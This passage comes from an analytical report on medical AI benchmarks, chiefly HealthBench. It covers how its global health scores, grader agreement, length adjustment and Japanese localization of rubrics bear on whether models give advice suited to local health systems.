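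A general criterion such as "get emergency help" is right in both London and Kampala, so nobody has to rewrite it for a new country. But the grader may then need to supply the local facts. For example, a grader could check a criterion like "recommends artemether-lumefantrine" against the text of the response. To apply "recommends a malaria drug that suits the region," it would have to know which drugs still work there, and if it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model being tested, it will accept the same mistakes.

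Models also seem to do better on general criteria. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0% on the full test and 90.6% on Consensus at the same setting. Differences in the scoring or the choice of conversations may explain some of this gap, but the Chinese test shows a similar pattern within single cases. Zheng and colleagues found that responses from 11 models met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across cases, such as those on communication and safety warnings, and 38.8% of those about the clinical content of one case. A high Consensus score is therefore weak evidence that a model can give the right advice for a particular clinic.

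OpenAI also used the consensus criteria to check the grader. It collected 60,896 judgments from 186 of its physicians on whether responses met these criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, and both rates were between 55% and 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Usually only two physicians judged each case. Physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether a response meets it.

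Much of the disagreement that the study could explain came from missing information. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or written ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the question was complete but the medicine was uncertain. An unstated location is one kind of missing context, and two physicians could assume different countries. The study didn't test this, and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

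All these judgments concern the 34 general criteria, so they are weak evidence of how well a grader handles the tens of thousands of specific ones. Other evidence suggests that graders differ on those. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader. The model scored 6.9 points above OpenAI's published figure on the full test and 6.4 points below it on Consensus. *MeditronFO* attributes the difference to the grader, which was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria. A third grader scored the model 16.3 points above OpenAI's figure on the full test. Two HealthBench scores are comparable only if the same grader produced both.

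### How well the design captures local fit

Writing a rubric for each conversation is the right basic design for this problem. A physician who knows that the user is in Brazil can ask for Brazilian numbers, and one who knows that the user has no money can give credit for care at home. Neither is possible with a single answer key. Whether a rubric includes such criteria depends on who writes it, and the figure of 60 countries doesn't show who wrote each one.

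HealthBench's country count includes every country where any of its 262 physicians has practiced. A doctor who trained in Lagos and has worked in Boston for 20 years adds two countries to the list, but may not know what a Nigerian clinic has in stock this year. The count also doesn't show whether a Kenyan doctor wrote the rubrics for Kenyan patients. The published judgments identify physicians only by anonymous codes, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess even the physicians' specialties from the cases those physicians had graded. OpenAI could help by publishing the country each rubric's author had in mind and the country where that author practices.

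A score for local fit is also hard to extract from the results. The 2026 study by Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 patient conversations for Japan and identified 335 criteria that needed changes specific to the Japanese health system. These are a reasonable sample of criteria that depend on place. Of the 335, 173 belonged to the completeness axis, 109 to accuracy, and only 42, or one in eight, to context awareness. A model could improve its context awareness score a good deal by asking more questions while still recommending drugs that the user can't buy.

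The global health score has the opposite problem, since it includes criteria that don't depend on place. If a conversation in this theme had 11 criteria worth 5 points each, two of them about local resources, a response that missed only those two would still score 45/55, or 0.82. Criteria that depend on place also appear in other themes, as in the hemophilia case. A better measure would be a separate score for the criteria that would change if the patient lived elsewhere, across all themes.

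HealthBench also has few cases like that of the feverish girl in the Ugandan village. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six public tests, including HealthBench. Across all six, 39 questions involved malaria, 25 involved tuberculosis, and 96.4% were in English. Even if every malaria question came from HealthBench, they would make up only about 1% of its consumer conversations. At most about 670 of those conversations can be in a language other than English, an average of 14 for each of the other 48 languages. The study left out questions from health professionals, where malaria may be more common, and a question in English can come from Kampala.

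OpenAI also sells the models that it tests. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system and its HealthBench results, warns of a possible conflict of interest when one company supplies both the benchmark and the models. OpenAI published the conversations, criteria and grading code, so outsiders can at least look for rubrics that favor one country's assumptions, as the Japanese researchers did.

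In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests responses to clinicians. Its 525 tasks were selected from 15,079 candidates, and each again has its own rubric. The tasks come from physicians' own conversations with a model, which removes the worry that a language model invented the patient's circumstances. The physicians came from 50 countries, so there are about ten tasks per country on average, too few for a reliable score for any one country.

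## What the HealthBench global health scores show

In OpenAI's original 2025 results, its model GPT-4.1 scored 0.398 on HealthBench's global health theme and 0.479 on the whole test. The 2025 study by Hisada and colleagues reprints the model's English-language scores for all seven themes.

| Theme | GPT-4.1 score |
|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 0.661 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 0.575 |
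| Responding under uncertainty | 0.493 |
| Response depth | 0.473 |
| Global health | 0.398 |
| Health data tasks | 0.398 |
| Context seeking | 0.377 |

Global health is the largest theme, so its low score pulls down the overall score. GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.50 on the other six themes together, 0.10 higher than on global health. But it scored the same on health data tasks as on global health, and lower on context seeking. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which turns HealthBench rubrics into training rewards, describes health data tasks as the worst theme for leading models in OpenAI's results. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, so its scores are now mainly a historical baseline.

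Few other systems have a published global health score. Ravichandran and colleagues reported that their company's assistant, DR.INFO, scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, against 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. They broke the result down by axis, not by theme. DR.INFO scored 0.62 on context awareness, compared with 0.16 for xAI's Grok 3, but this can't replace a global health score because most criteria that depend on place belong to other axes. In a second comparison, with two rival assistants, they spread 100 conversations evenly over the seven themes. They didn't publish a global health score for this comparison, and the roughly 14 conversations on that theme would be too few for a useful one.

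The most recent theme scores are for Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 English HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries. On the accuracy and completeness criteria, the summaries earned 19.5% of the available points for global health. The next-lowest theme, context seeking, got 35.2%, and emergency referrals got 62.0%. These figures leave out the other three axes, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4.1's own scores. The researchers set the search location to the United States for every question, which may have made the global health questions harder to answer well.

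### Almost no failures, but many lost points

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much more favorable global health result. Using cases from HealthBench Consensus, it reports how often models failed to adjust when the global health context was ambiguous, meaning that diseases, standard care or access to care might differ. The table shows these failure rates alongside OpenAI's total scores for the same models.

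| Model | Failed to adjust | HealthBench | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 32.0 | 88.7 |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 50.1 | 91.8 |
| o1 | 7.1% | 41.8 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 6.2% | 59.8 | 92.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 5.3% | 54.3 | 94.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.5% | 64.1 | 96.5 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.0% | 67.2 | 95.7 |

The model with no detected failures to adjust, gpt-5-thinking, still missed about a third of the points on the full test. OpenAI's o4-mini scored eight points higher than o1 on the full test but more often failed to adjust its answers to where the patient was. Answers can apparently become more complete without becoming better suited to the patient's location.

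One response can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose a mother writes that her three-year-old has had a fever for two days, and doesn't mention where they live. The model lists the danger signs, explains that the need for a malaria test depends on the country, and asks which country she is in. This response passes a general criterion about adjusting to context. Suppose the full rubric gives 5 points for that adjustment, 8 for the danger signs, 7 for naming the usual malaria drug, 8 for the dose and 5 for what to do if the clinic has no tests. The response earns only the first two, so it scores 13 of 33 points, or 0.39, even though it adjusted to context.

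When the user's country is unknown, asking for it may be the best response, since the right drug depends on the country. HealthBench grades only the next reply, so a model that responds with a question never gets to use the answer. A reply based on a correct guess about the country could score higher.

The same difference appears on real rubrics when the same grader scores the same AI Overviews. The summaries earned 84.2% of the points on consensus criteria but 38.2% on all criteria. When Agnoli and colleagues looked only at accuracy and completeness, the summaries met 91% of the general criteria and 43% of those specific to one question. A low failure rate on HealthBench Consensus and a low score on the full test can therefore both be correct.

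The true failure rate could also be higher than the reported 0.0%. If a test found no failures in 300 conversations, for example, the true rate could still be about 1%. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. If one in ten of them asked something that depends on the setting, a 1% failure rate would affect about 230,000 people a week.

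### Why a global health score can be low

A model may score low on global health because it leaves out details that matter everywhere, and the evidence is strongest for this explanation. A low score could also mean that the model gives advice for the wrong place, which is the more obvious explanation, or that the rubrics are harsher than those in other themes.

Across all themes, 89% of the accuracy points that the AI Overviews lost were for missing content, and 11% were for stated errors. Summaries in global health, the theme with the lowest score, also seem to have lost most of their points for missing content. Some rubrics include a false or harmful claim that a response should avoid. When a global health rubric included such a claim, 18.3% of the summaries made it, compared with 22.2% across all themes.

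The models' advice may still fit local conditions poorly, because a missing detail can be a local one, such as where the Indian dog-bite patient can find immunoglobulin. The grader records that omission the same way as a missing reminder to wash the wound, which is the same advice in every country.

The scores offer some indirect evidence that location matters. Google's summaries scored far lower on global health than on any other theme, while GPT-4.1 scored the same on global health as on one other theme and higher than on another. Unlike GPT-4.1, Google received a US location with every question, which may have pulled its summaries toward American advice, though the two systems differ in many other ways. Repeating the searches with the location set to the country in each question would be an easy way to test this.

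The third explanation, harsher rubrics, is also partly right, at least in the comparison with emergency referrals. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which describes a way to train models on rubrics, gives an emergency referral example in which a woman who gave birth a month ago reports severe mood swings every day. As in the hemophilia case, one sentence about emergency help is worth 20 points. A model can learn to add that sentence to every worrying conversation in any country, changing only the phone number, but no single malaria drug or referral route works everywhere.

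Agnoli and colleagues checked how much advice to seek care contributed to the scores. They classed emergency referrals and response depth as high-risk themes, and global health, context seeking and health data tasks as low-risk ones, because a poor answer in the second group is less often immediately dangerous. The high-risk group scored 52.4% and the low-risk group 26.7%. Without the criteria about seeking care, the scores were 35.9% and 22.5%. The gap fell from about 26 points to 13, so roughly half of it came from points for sending people to a doctor or hospital.

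That grouping also seems wrong for a poor rural clinic, where a generic answer about a snakebite or a feverish infant can kill the patient, even if the same answer would only be unhelpful in Boston.

### OpenAI's reports in 2026

When OpenAI launched HealthBench, it charted error rates on the consensus criteria by theme, as The Decoder showed. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 still gave a separate figure for global health. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gave only total scores for HealthBench, its two subsets and HealthBench Professional. The larger of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.0 on HealthBench, 31.4 on HealthBench Hard and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus. These totals don't show whether its advice for low-income countries improved or got worse.

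The August 2026 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's quick everyday model, which scored 51.4 on HealthBench. OpenAI adjusted the new models' scores for length. A year earlier, gpt-5-thinking had scored 67.2, but that score was unadjusted and the model reasons before it answers, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse overall.

Scores are adjusted for length because long responses have more chances to satisfy criteria, even when the extra text doesn't help the reader. OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness and estimated how much the score rose with length. A response of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. On HealthBench, the score falls by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and rises by the same amount for every 500 below it. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses averaged 1,514 characters, so its raw score of 52.1 rose by about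 2.9 points to 55.0.

On HealthBench Consensus, the adjustment is only 0.20 points per 500 characters, so extra text earns about 15 times as many points on the full test as on these general criteria. This fits the evidence that models lose points on the full test mainly by leaving out detail. At the full test's rate, about 1,350 extra characters, or a little over 200 words, would be worth the eight-point gap between GPT-4.1's global health and overall scores. The comparison is rough because OpenAI publishes no separate rate for global health and estimated this one on a mix of its own models.

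Longer answers aren't necessarily better for a clinic. A model could score points by listing the recommended treatment for five countries, but a nurse would then have to find the one for her own country, perhaps on a small phone with a sick child in front of her.

HealthBench Consensus is also nearly saturated. The four models in the August report all scored between 94.6 and 95.5, so the test barely distinguishes them. The measure of failures to adjust reached its limit even earlier, at 0.0%, so later models can't improve on it. That would be a sensible reason to stop reporting the measure, although OpenAI doesn't give a reason.

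The full test has also stopped separating models, but at much lower scores. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran HealthBench on eight models, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a small open model, Qwen3.8 27B. None came close to a perfect score, but the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points, so *InclusionMed* excluded HealthBench from its index of medical AI tests.

Many criteria may reward details that one physician wanted and another would have left out. That seems more plausible than such a mixed group of models all having the same gaps in medical knowledge. If so, part of any low theme score measures disagreement with the rubric's author, which a better model would not fix. The rubric can also be wrong for the place, as when the Indian chatbot lost credit over a list of American fish.

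In June 2026, for a newer comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. According to OpenAI, both the older models and the physicians failed to tailor their advice to the local health system more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

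This is encouraging, but the report gives no rates for this kind of failure and doesn't identify the countries involved. A doctor in Boston answering a question from Malawi is also a weak standard for local advice. For a rural clinic, a fairer comparison would be a nurse who works there and knows what it has in stock.

### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has no global health theme and so gives no global health score. It sorts its tasks by the kind of work a clinician wants done, such as advice on a patient's care, documentation or medical research. Overall scores still differ between models. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 after the length adjustment, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0.

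The closest thing to a global health result comes from the InclusionMed Collaboration, which used language models to label what each criterion tests. One of its eight labels is "context and resource adaptation." On the HealthBench Professional criteria with this label, the ten best models on the collaboration's index had pass rates from 69.6% (Kimi K3) to 85.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol). Their median of 79.7% was the highest for any of the eight labels. The median was 72.4% for medical accuracy and 66.1%, the lowest, for gathering missing information.

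The pass rate near 80% is weak evidence that current models are best at adapting to local resources. Across all five tests in the group's index, only 27 of 2,331 criteria have that label, so HealthBench Professional can't contain more than 27. With so few criteria, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The criteria may also be easy. A high pass rate on them is compatible with a low score on the old theme, which includes criteria that don't depend on place.

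Few of the tasks are identifiably set in poor countries. The InclusionMed Collaboration could identify the country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its five tests, and 318 of those were in the United States. So at most 20 of HealthBench Professional's 525 tasks have an identifiable setting anywhere else, although physicians in 50 countries contributed to it. Some of the tasks with no identifiable country may come from low-income countries, but without that context a model has little to adapt to and the grader has little to check.

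The scoring code may have removed some context from the conversations. *MDIA* notes that in 115 of the 525 conversations the clinician refines the question in a second message, and that OpenAI's reference code passed only the last message to the model. If a doctor mentioned a rural clinic without a laboratory in the first message and asked about treatment in the second, the model would not receive that detail but could still lose points under the rubric for ignoring it.

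### What this means for a rural clinic

Since 2025, OpenAI's best models have rarely ignored the possibility that the setting matters, at least in the HealthBench conversations that physicians chose to test this. The nurse at the Ugandan district clinic can reasonably expect such a model to allow for where she works, or to ask about it.

The HealthBench global health scores can't be used to estimate how often a model's advice would be right for someone at a clinic in Uganda. GPT-4.1's score of 0.398 includes points for general advice, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the model's advice suited poor countries. Even with its 0.0% result, gpt-5-thinking could have recognized that Uganda differs from the United States and then recommended a malaria drug that the clinic doesn't stock, so the result doesn't mean that its advice was always safe there.

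Some of HealthBench's infection questions also don't match her patients' circumstances. Rajkomar and colleagues counted 425 consumer questions about general infections, of which 81 were related to travel and 66 were about fever with no stated cause. Travelers often return to a well-equipped health system, so good advice for them may not help a family that lives eight hours from a hospital.

Anyone can produce a current global health score, because the conversations and rubrics are public. Inspect Evals includes a breakdown by theme, though it is off by default. For the nurse, a small test from her own district would probably be more useful. Fifty real cases would be enough to start, if the rubrics named the drugs she has in stock and the hospital that accepts her patients. The test should also let the model ask a question, and the rubrics should cover how it uses the answer.

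## HealthBench adapted to Japan

A HealthBench rubric fits the health system that its author had in mind. To use the test in another country, researchers can translate the rubrics, which may then not fit, or localize the test, which means also rewriting it for that country's health system. Researchers in Japan have tried both and graded the same answers under translated and localized rubrics, so we can estimate how many grades change when the rubric fits the country.

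### What happened with translation alone

Hisada and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 conversations into Japanese, answer them in Japanese and grade the answers against the original English criteria. GPT-4.1's score fell from OpenAI's published 0.479 to 0.446. It fell in all seven themes, and most in global health, from 0.398 to 0.338.

Some of this drop may be unrelated to Japan, because OpenAI ran the test several times and the Japanese researchers ran it only once, and the two may have treated negative scores differently. The scores on individual axes are more informative. Accuracy fell only from 0.604 to 0.536, while instruction following fell from 0.631 to 0.395. If GPT-4.1 knew less medicine in Japanese, accuracy should have fallen most. The researchers attribute the pattern to the grader reading the English criteria too literally.

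In one example, a user newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asks what to eat, and the model suggests lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The grader gave the answer no credit, partly because it left out foods on the rubric's list, such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The grader also faulted the answer for not advising the user to eat more protein to stay full, which is a fair criticism in any country.

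LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese-built model, did far worse, scoring −0.062 overall. When a user with sickle cell anemia who couldn't see a doctor asked about painkillers, it named two common ones but gave no doses and left out danger signs such as chest pain and fever, omissions that would be just as serious in the United States.

Hisada and colleagues then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash which parts of HealthBench would work in Japan. It judged 82% of the scenarios directly applicable, but only 39% of what the study calls rubric criteria. The model seems to have judged whole rubrics, because the three counts behind the 39% sum to exactly 5,000, one for each conversation, whereas HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. A rubric needs adjusting if even one of its criteria does. If each rubric had 11 criteria and the unsuitable ones were scattered at random, only about 8% of criteria would have to be unsuitable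 to leave about 40% of rubrics directly applicable (0.92^11 ≈ 0.40).

No physician checked these judgments, and they vary in quality. The rubric for the psoriasis patient who couldn't afford the clinic allows short unsupervised use of clobetasol, and the model was right to flag it because that steroid is available only on prescription in Japan. The model also marked a question about a lung infection in cystic fibrosis as needing adjustment, because the disease is very rare in Japan. That seems a weaker reason, since a Japanese patient with cystic fibrosis presumably needs much the same drugs.

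### How physicians rewrote 79 cases

Hisada and colleagues brought in eight Japanese physicians for their 2026 study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first translated the conversations and rubrics, and this translation later served as the comparison. The model then searched for Japanese sources for 300 candidate cases, such as government agencies, medical societies and package inserts. For each criterion, it proposed keeping the translation, replacing a detail with a local one or reworking the content. It wasn't allowed to add or delete criteria or change their points.

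Five of the physicians went through 80 of these cases. For each criterion, they could accept the draft, return to the plain translation, write their own version, or delete the criterion. They could also change the points. Two other physicians then reviewed each case without knowing whether a person or a model had written the text, and a group that included physicians settled the remaining disagreements. The group dropped one case, a request to translate English into French. The result, JHealthBench-L, has 79 patient consultations and 1,022 criteria.

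Many of the changes were simple swaps. Brazil's ambulance number became 119, and American blood-pressure stages became those of the Japanese guideline. But a swap can introduce an error. In a pilot case originally in Italian, about a cough syrup, putting a Japanese product's name into the criterion would have penalized a true statement. The Japanese product has different ingredients, so the whole criterion needed new logic.

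The physicians accepted the model's draft for 80.7% of criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and wrote their own version for 4.4%. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the results. These figures probably somewhat overstate the quality of the model's drafts, because the first physician could see the draft while working and the reviewers saw only text that a physician had already approved.

Only five criteria still had foreign assumptions at the review stage, but all five looked Japanese at first glance. In one, the name of a Japanese institution had replaced a foreign one, but the service it was supposed to provide doesn't exist in Japan. The model also tended to add detail, while the physicians removed duplicates and set the point values.

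### One answer, two scores

The chest-pain conversation from Brazil most clearly shows the effect of translating a rubric without localizing it. The conversation's Japanese version needed no local changes, so the models received the same text whichever rubric the grader used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive, and mentioned #7119, a Japanese advice line. This response scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the localized one, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed.

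The translated rubric still required responses to give Brazilian emergency numbers and advise taking aspirin. The original was well written for Brazil, and the error came from using it in Japan.

The 18 models in the study each answered three times, for a total of 54 responses. Under the localized rubric, 48 of these earned the 9 points for the emergency number. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the number. Under the translated rubric, no response earned the points, even though 48 evidently gave the correct number for Japan.

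Hisada and colleagues chose this case because it shows the effect clearly, but most cases changed much less. Across the 44 conversations that were identical in both versions, localizing the rubric raised scores by an average of 0.018, and the margin of error includes zero.

### Why stable rankings can hide wrong grades

Looking only at the ranking of the 18 models, one could conclude that localization was hardly worth the trouble. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, which compares them one pair of models at a time:

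tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eighteen models make 153 pairs. The translated and localized tests rank 139 of these pairs in the same order and 14 in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau is (139 − 14)/153, or 0.817. The average score rose by just 0.027.

The individual verdicts changed much more. The researchers graded identical responses under both rubrics and counted how often the verdict flipped.

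| Criteria | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Same text and points in both versions | 7.3% |
| Translated again, with no change of substance | 10.7% |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7% |
| Adapted specifically to Japan | 25.5% |

The 7.3% is noise, since the grader sometimes grades the same criterion differently the second time. Subtracting it leaves about ten percentage points for the modified criteria as a group and about 18 for those adapted to Japan. Localization also removed some false penalties. Responses were penalized 7.1 percentage points less often on the Japan-specific criteria that subtract points.

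Model rankings can stay correct despite these errors because a bad criterion often lowers every model's score by a similar amount. Suppose two models deserve 24 and 18 points out of 30, but a criterion with the wrong country's emergency number takes 9 points from each. The better model still ranks first, with 15 points to the other's 9, although both scores are wrong. Errors can also cancel out, as when a response misses credit for one piece of local advice and gets undeserved credit for another.

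The gap between models' scores can change even when their ranking doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5 led Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by 0.20 on the translated test and by 0.30 on the localized one. The translated test understated the lead of a model that was good at giving advice suited to Japan. Some of the 0.10 increase comes from localized conversations and repaired criteria, so it doesn't measure this effect alone.

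A stable ranking may be good enough for choosing between models, but not for using the rubrics as a reward in training, because the model then learns from a mistake in even one rubric, regardless of the average over 79 cases.

Suppose a developer trains a model for Japan on the translated chest-pain rubric. The model writes four answers, three with Japan's ambulance number, 119, and one with Brazil's, 192. In this made-up example, each answer earns 15 of 30 points for everything else. The three correct answers score 0.50, and the one with the Brazilian number earns 9 more points and scores 0.80. The group average is 0.575, so the advantage, measured in standard deviations, is about +1.7 for the wrong number and −0.6 for each right one. Training would make the model more likely to give Japanese patients Brazil's number. Under a Japanese rubric, the signs would be reversed.

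If all four answers give 119, they lose the same 9 points and the criterion doesn't change their relative scores. Since none of the 54 responses met the translated criterion, this mistake might do little harm.

The aspirin criterion could do more harm, because answers may differ on it. If two of the four answers suggest aspirin and two don't, the penalty for leaving it out lowers the scores of the two that don't, and training pushes the model toward the advice the Brazilian rubric favors.

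### Mistakes in the original rubrics

Roughly a third of the 67 items that the Japanese reviewers flagged had problems that were already in HealthBench before translation. Such problems affect about 2% of the criteria in these 79 cases, which aren't a random sample of the full test.

One breastfeeding user who takes the antidepressant sertraline for postpartum depression asks when to take her dose to feel less groggy. The original rubric gives 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip doses, but deducts 10 for recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. The same advice could meet both criteria and lose 3 points overall. The Japanese physicians changed the 7-point credit to a 10-point penalty because stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse.

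In another case, about a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure, a response loses 8 points for explaining what to do when the emergency services arrive. This is good advice, so the physicians changed the score to +8. A rubric on leg cramps adds 9 points for advising medical care if the cramps persist and subtracts 9 for failing to advise it, so the same advice counts twice. One criterion breaks off after "Uses heavily technical terms like."

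These defects also affect anyone who uses HealthBench in English. They complicate the Japanese comparison because they were fixed in the localized test but remain in the translation. Hisada and colleagues therefore labeled the reason for each change. They put 58 criteria with general improvements in a separate group, so the 25.5% flip rate covers only the changes specific to Japan.

### What improved the Japanese answers

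On the Japan-specific criteria, the 18 models averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.21 for Qwen3-8B to 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Further pretraining in Japanese greatly improved Qwen3-8B's score. Two versions of Swallow, which adds this training to Qwen3-8B, scored 0.39. The original Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, scored 0.30.

The gain was smaller for the larger model. The two 32B versions of Swallow improved on Qwen3-32B by 0.06 and 0.08 on these criteria, and only the second gain was statistically significant. This is consistent with small models lacking local knowledge that larger ones already have, but two sizes of one model family aren't enough to establish it.

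Weblab-MedLLM is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b further trained on synthetic text based on Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams. It scored only 0.014 higher than the original model on the Japan-specific criteria. This is weak evidence against this kind of training, because it comes from a single pair of models that also ran in different numerical formats.

A version of the Japanese model LLM-jp-4 that reasons before answering scored 0.136 higher on these criteria than the version that doesn't. Reasoning may help the model make better use of its knowledge, but the reasoning version's typical answer was also about a third longer, which may explain part of the gain.

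### Tests from Brazil and China

HealthBench-BR, introduced in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,780 statements that GPT-5.2 wrote from 178 official Brazilian guidelines. Despite its name, it isn't a Brazilian version of HealthBench. Half the statements are true, and the other half have one changed detail, such as a dose, so guessing scores 50%. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 79.3% on the half of the guidelines reserved for testing. The benchmark measures whether a model knows the national recommendation when asked directly, so a model could do well and still give a Brazilian patient American advice.

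Abonizio and colleagues also trained a small open model on rewritten versions of the guidelines and used half of the true-or-false statements as a reward. Its score on the true-or-false test rose from 59.4% to 83.9%. The reward step alone added 12.8 points, but accuracy on a separate set of open-ended questions slipped from 86.3% to 85.4%, so the reward mainly improved the skill it measured. The untrained model scored even higher on the true-or-false test, 90.0%, when it was given relevant passages from the guidelines.

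The Chinese test by Zheng and colleagues is closer to HealthBench because physicians wrote rubrics for open-ended cases, but it started from Chinese practice rather than from someone else's conversations. The physicians worked from a list of 73 general criteria. Some concern national rules and conventions, such as telling users to call 120 in an emergency, preferring Chinese guidelines and avoiding drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. Others concern resources, namely where the user lives, which level of hospital is within reach, what the user can afford and whether the advice is feasible under those conditions.

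Building a test this way is expensive. Each Chinese case took about 8 to 16 hours of physicians' time to write and another 2 to 4 to check, while the Japanese team budgeted one hour per case. The Japanese physicians' fees were about 860,000 yen for 80 cases. A health ministry with little money therefore has good reason to adapt an existing test, if the original covers the right problems.

### What Japan cannot show about scarcity

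Japan is a rich country, and most of the examples of localization replace one working service with another. For example, a Japanese ambulance number replaces a Brazilian one, and the Japanese version recommends a different form of the blood thinner heparin. Of more than 1,000 criteria, the team deleted only 18, and it added 10, so the basic structure of the advice changed little.

The emergency-number criterion would be much less likely to work in the Ugandan village eight hours from a hospital. If no ambulance serves the village, changing the phone number would not fix the criterion. The rubric would need new criteria on who has a vehicle, what the family can pay and which drug to give before the journey. GPT-5.5's instructions would have prevented it from adding these, but a physician could have added them.

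The drafting method also depends on what a model can find online. A package insert shows whether a drug is approved in Japan, but someone who works at the clinic would have to report whether the drug is in stock this week. Because the Japanese study left out conversations with clinicians, it doesn't test advice to a nurse who is deciding how to use the supplies she has.

The Japanese results also can't be used to update HealthBench's global health scores. When the researchers had models re-sort the localized cases into the original themes, the labels matched only 40–50% of the time, and the global health theme no longer meant anything because every case now belonged to one country.

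Grading one answer under two rubrics would still work well for studying scarcity. Researchers could collect answers about a feverish three-year-old in Uganda and grade each one twice, under a rubric for the hospital in Kampala and a rubric for the village. Both rubrics would follow the same national guideline, so any changes in grade beyond the grader's usual noise would come mainly from differences in drugs, staff and transport.

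## Asking models for one country's guidelines

A doctor who gets American advice from a model can tell it which country's guideline to follow, but with models from early 2025, this often failed to change the advice. Those models followed US guidelines far more reliably than other countries' guidelines. Putting the guideline's text in the prompt helped much more than naming it.

### Bowel cancer screening in four countries

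In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) put the same 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 from Hamilton in Canada, London, Verona in Italy and Cluj-Napoca in Romania. The invented patients differed in age and family history, and the questions covered who needs screening, what to do after a positive test and how soon to check again. The researchers named no medical society in the prompts, to avoid steering the model, so this is a looser test than asking for a particular guideline.

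| Country | Full match | Partial match | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 27 (50%) | 23 (43%) | 4 (7%) |
| Italy | 34 (63%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (9%) |
| Romania | 22 (41%) | 32 (59%) | 0 (0%) |
| United Kingdom | 30 (56%) | 17 (31%) | 7 (13%) |

A partial match agreed with the local standard in part but left out key details or contained minor errors. Romania had the fewest full matches but was the only country with no wrong answers. If partial matches count as acceptable, Romania comes first with 100% and the UK last with 87%.

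The grading also differed by country. The researchers compared the Canadian and British answers with published guidelines. Italy and Romania have no national guidelines that cover all the cases, so two colorectal surgeons from each country judged the answers against local practice. The Romanian surgeons marked all of the last 24 cases as partial matches, while 16 of the same cases were full matches in Canada and 14 in the UK. This run looks more like the result of a missing national standard than 24 separate mistakes. The percentages therefore can't show which country's medicine ChatGPT knew best.

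In one clear error, ChatGPT recommended yearly screening for a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed, but guidelines recommend screening every three years. For a 38-year-old who had two close relatives diagnosed before age 50, it correctly advised colonoscopies from age 40 or from ten years before the earliest diagnosis in the family. In several answers, ChatGPT's heading didn't match the advice below it, which could mislead a surgeon in a hurry.

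The language of the question made almost no difference. Asking in Italian raised one case from a partial to a full match, and asking in Romanian changed no grades.

The study had no American comparison, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's errors came from following US practice. The Canadian result gives some reason to doubt that they did. The researchers judged the Canadian answers against North American guidelines, which should have favored a model that leans toward American advice, but only half of the answers fully matched.

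### Brain and spine scans under conflicting guidelines

Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026). They found 30 situations in which a US medical society disagrees with a French, British, Canadian or European one about whether, when or how to scan a patient, or which scan to use. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols start with a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, while French ones favor early MRI.

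The researchers wrote one fictional patient for each conflict and asked about each patient twice, once naming the US guideline and once naming the other guideline. That made 60 prompts per model. They then repeated the prompts with web search on, and again with the full guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows how often the advice followed the guideline named in the prompt.

| Model | Guideline | Name only | With web search | With full text |
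|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | US | 86.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Other | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
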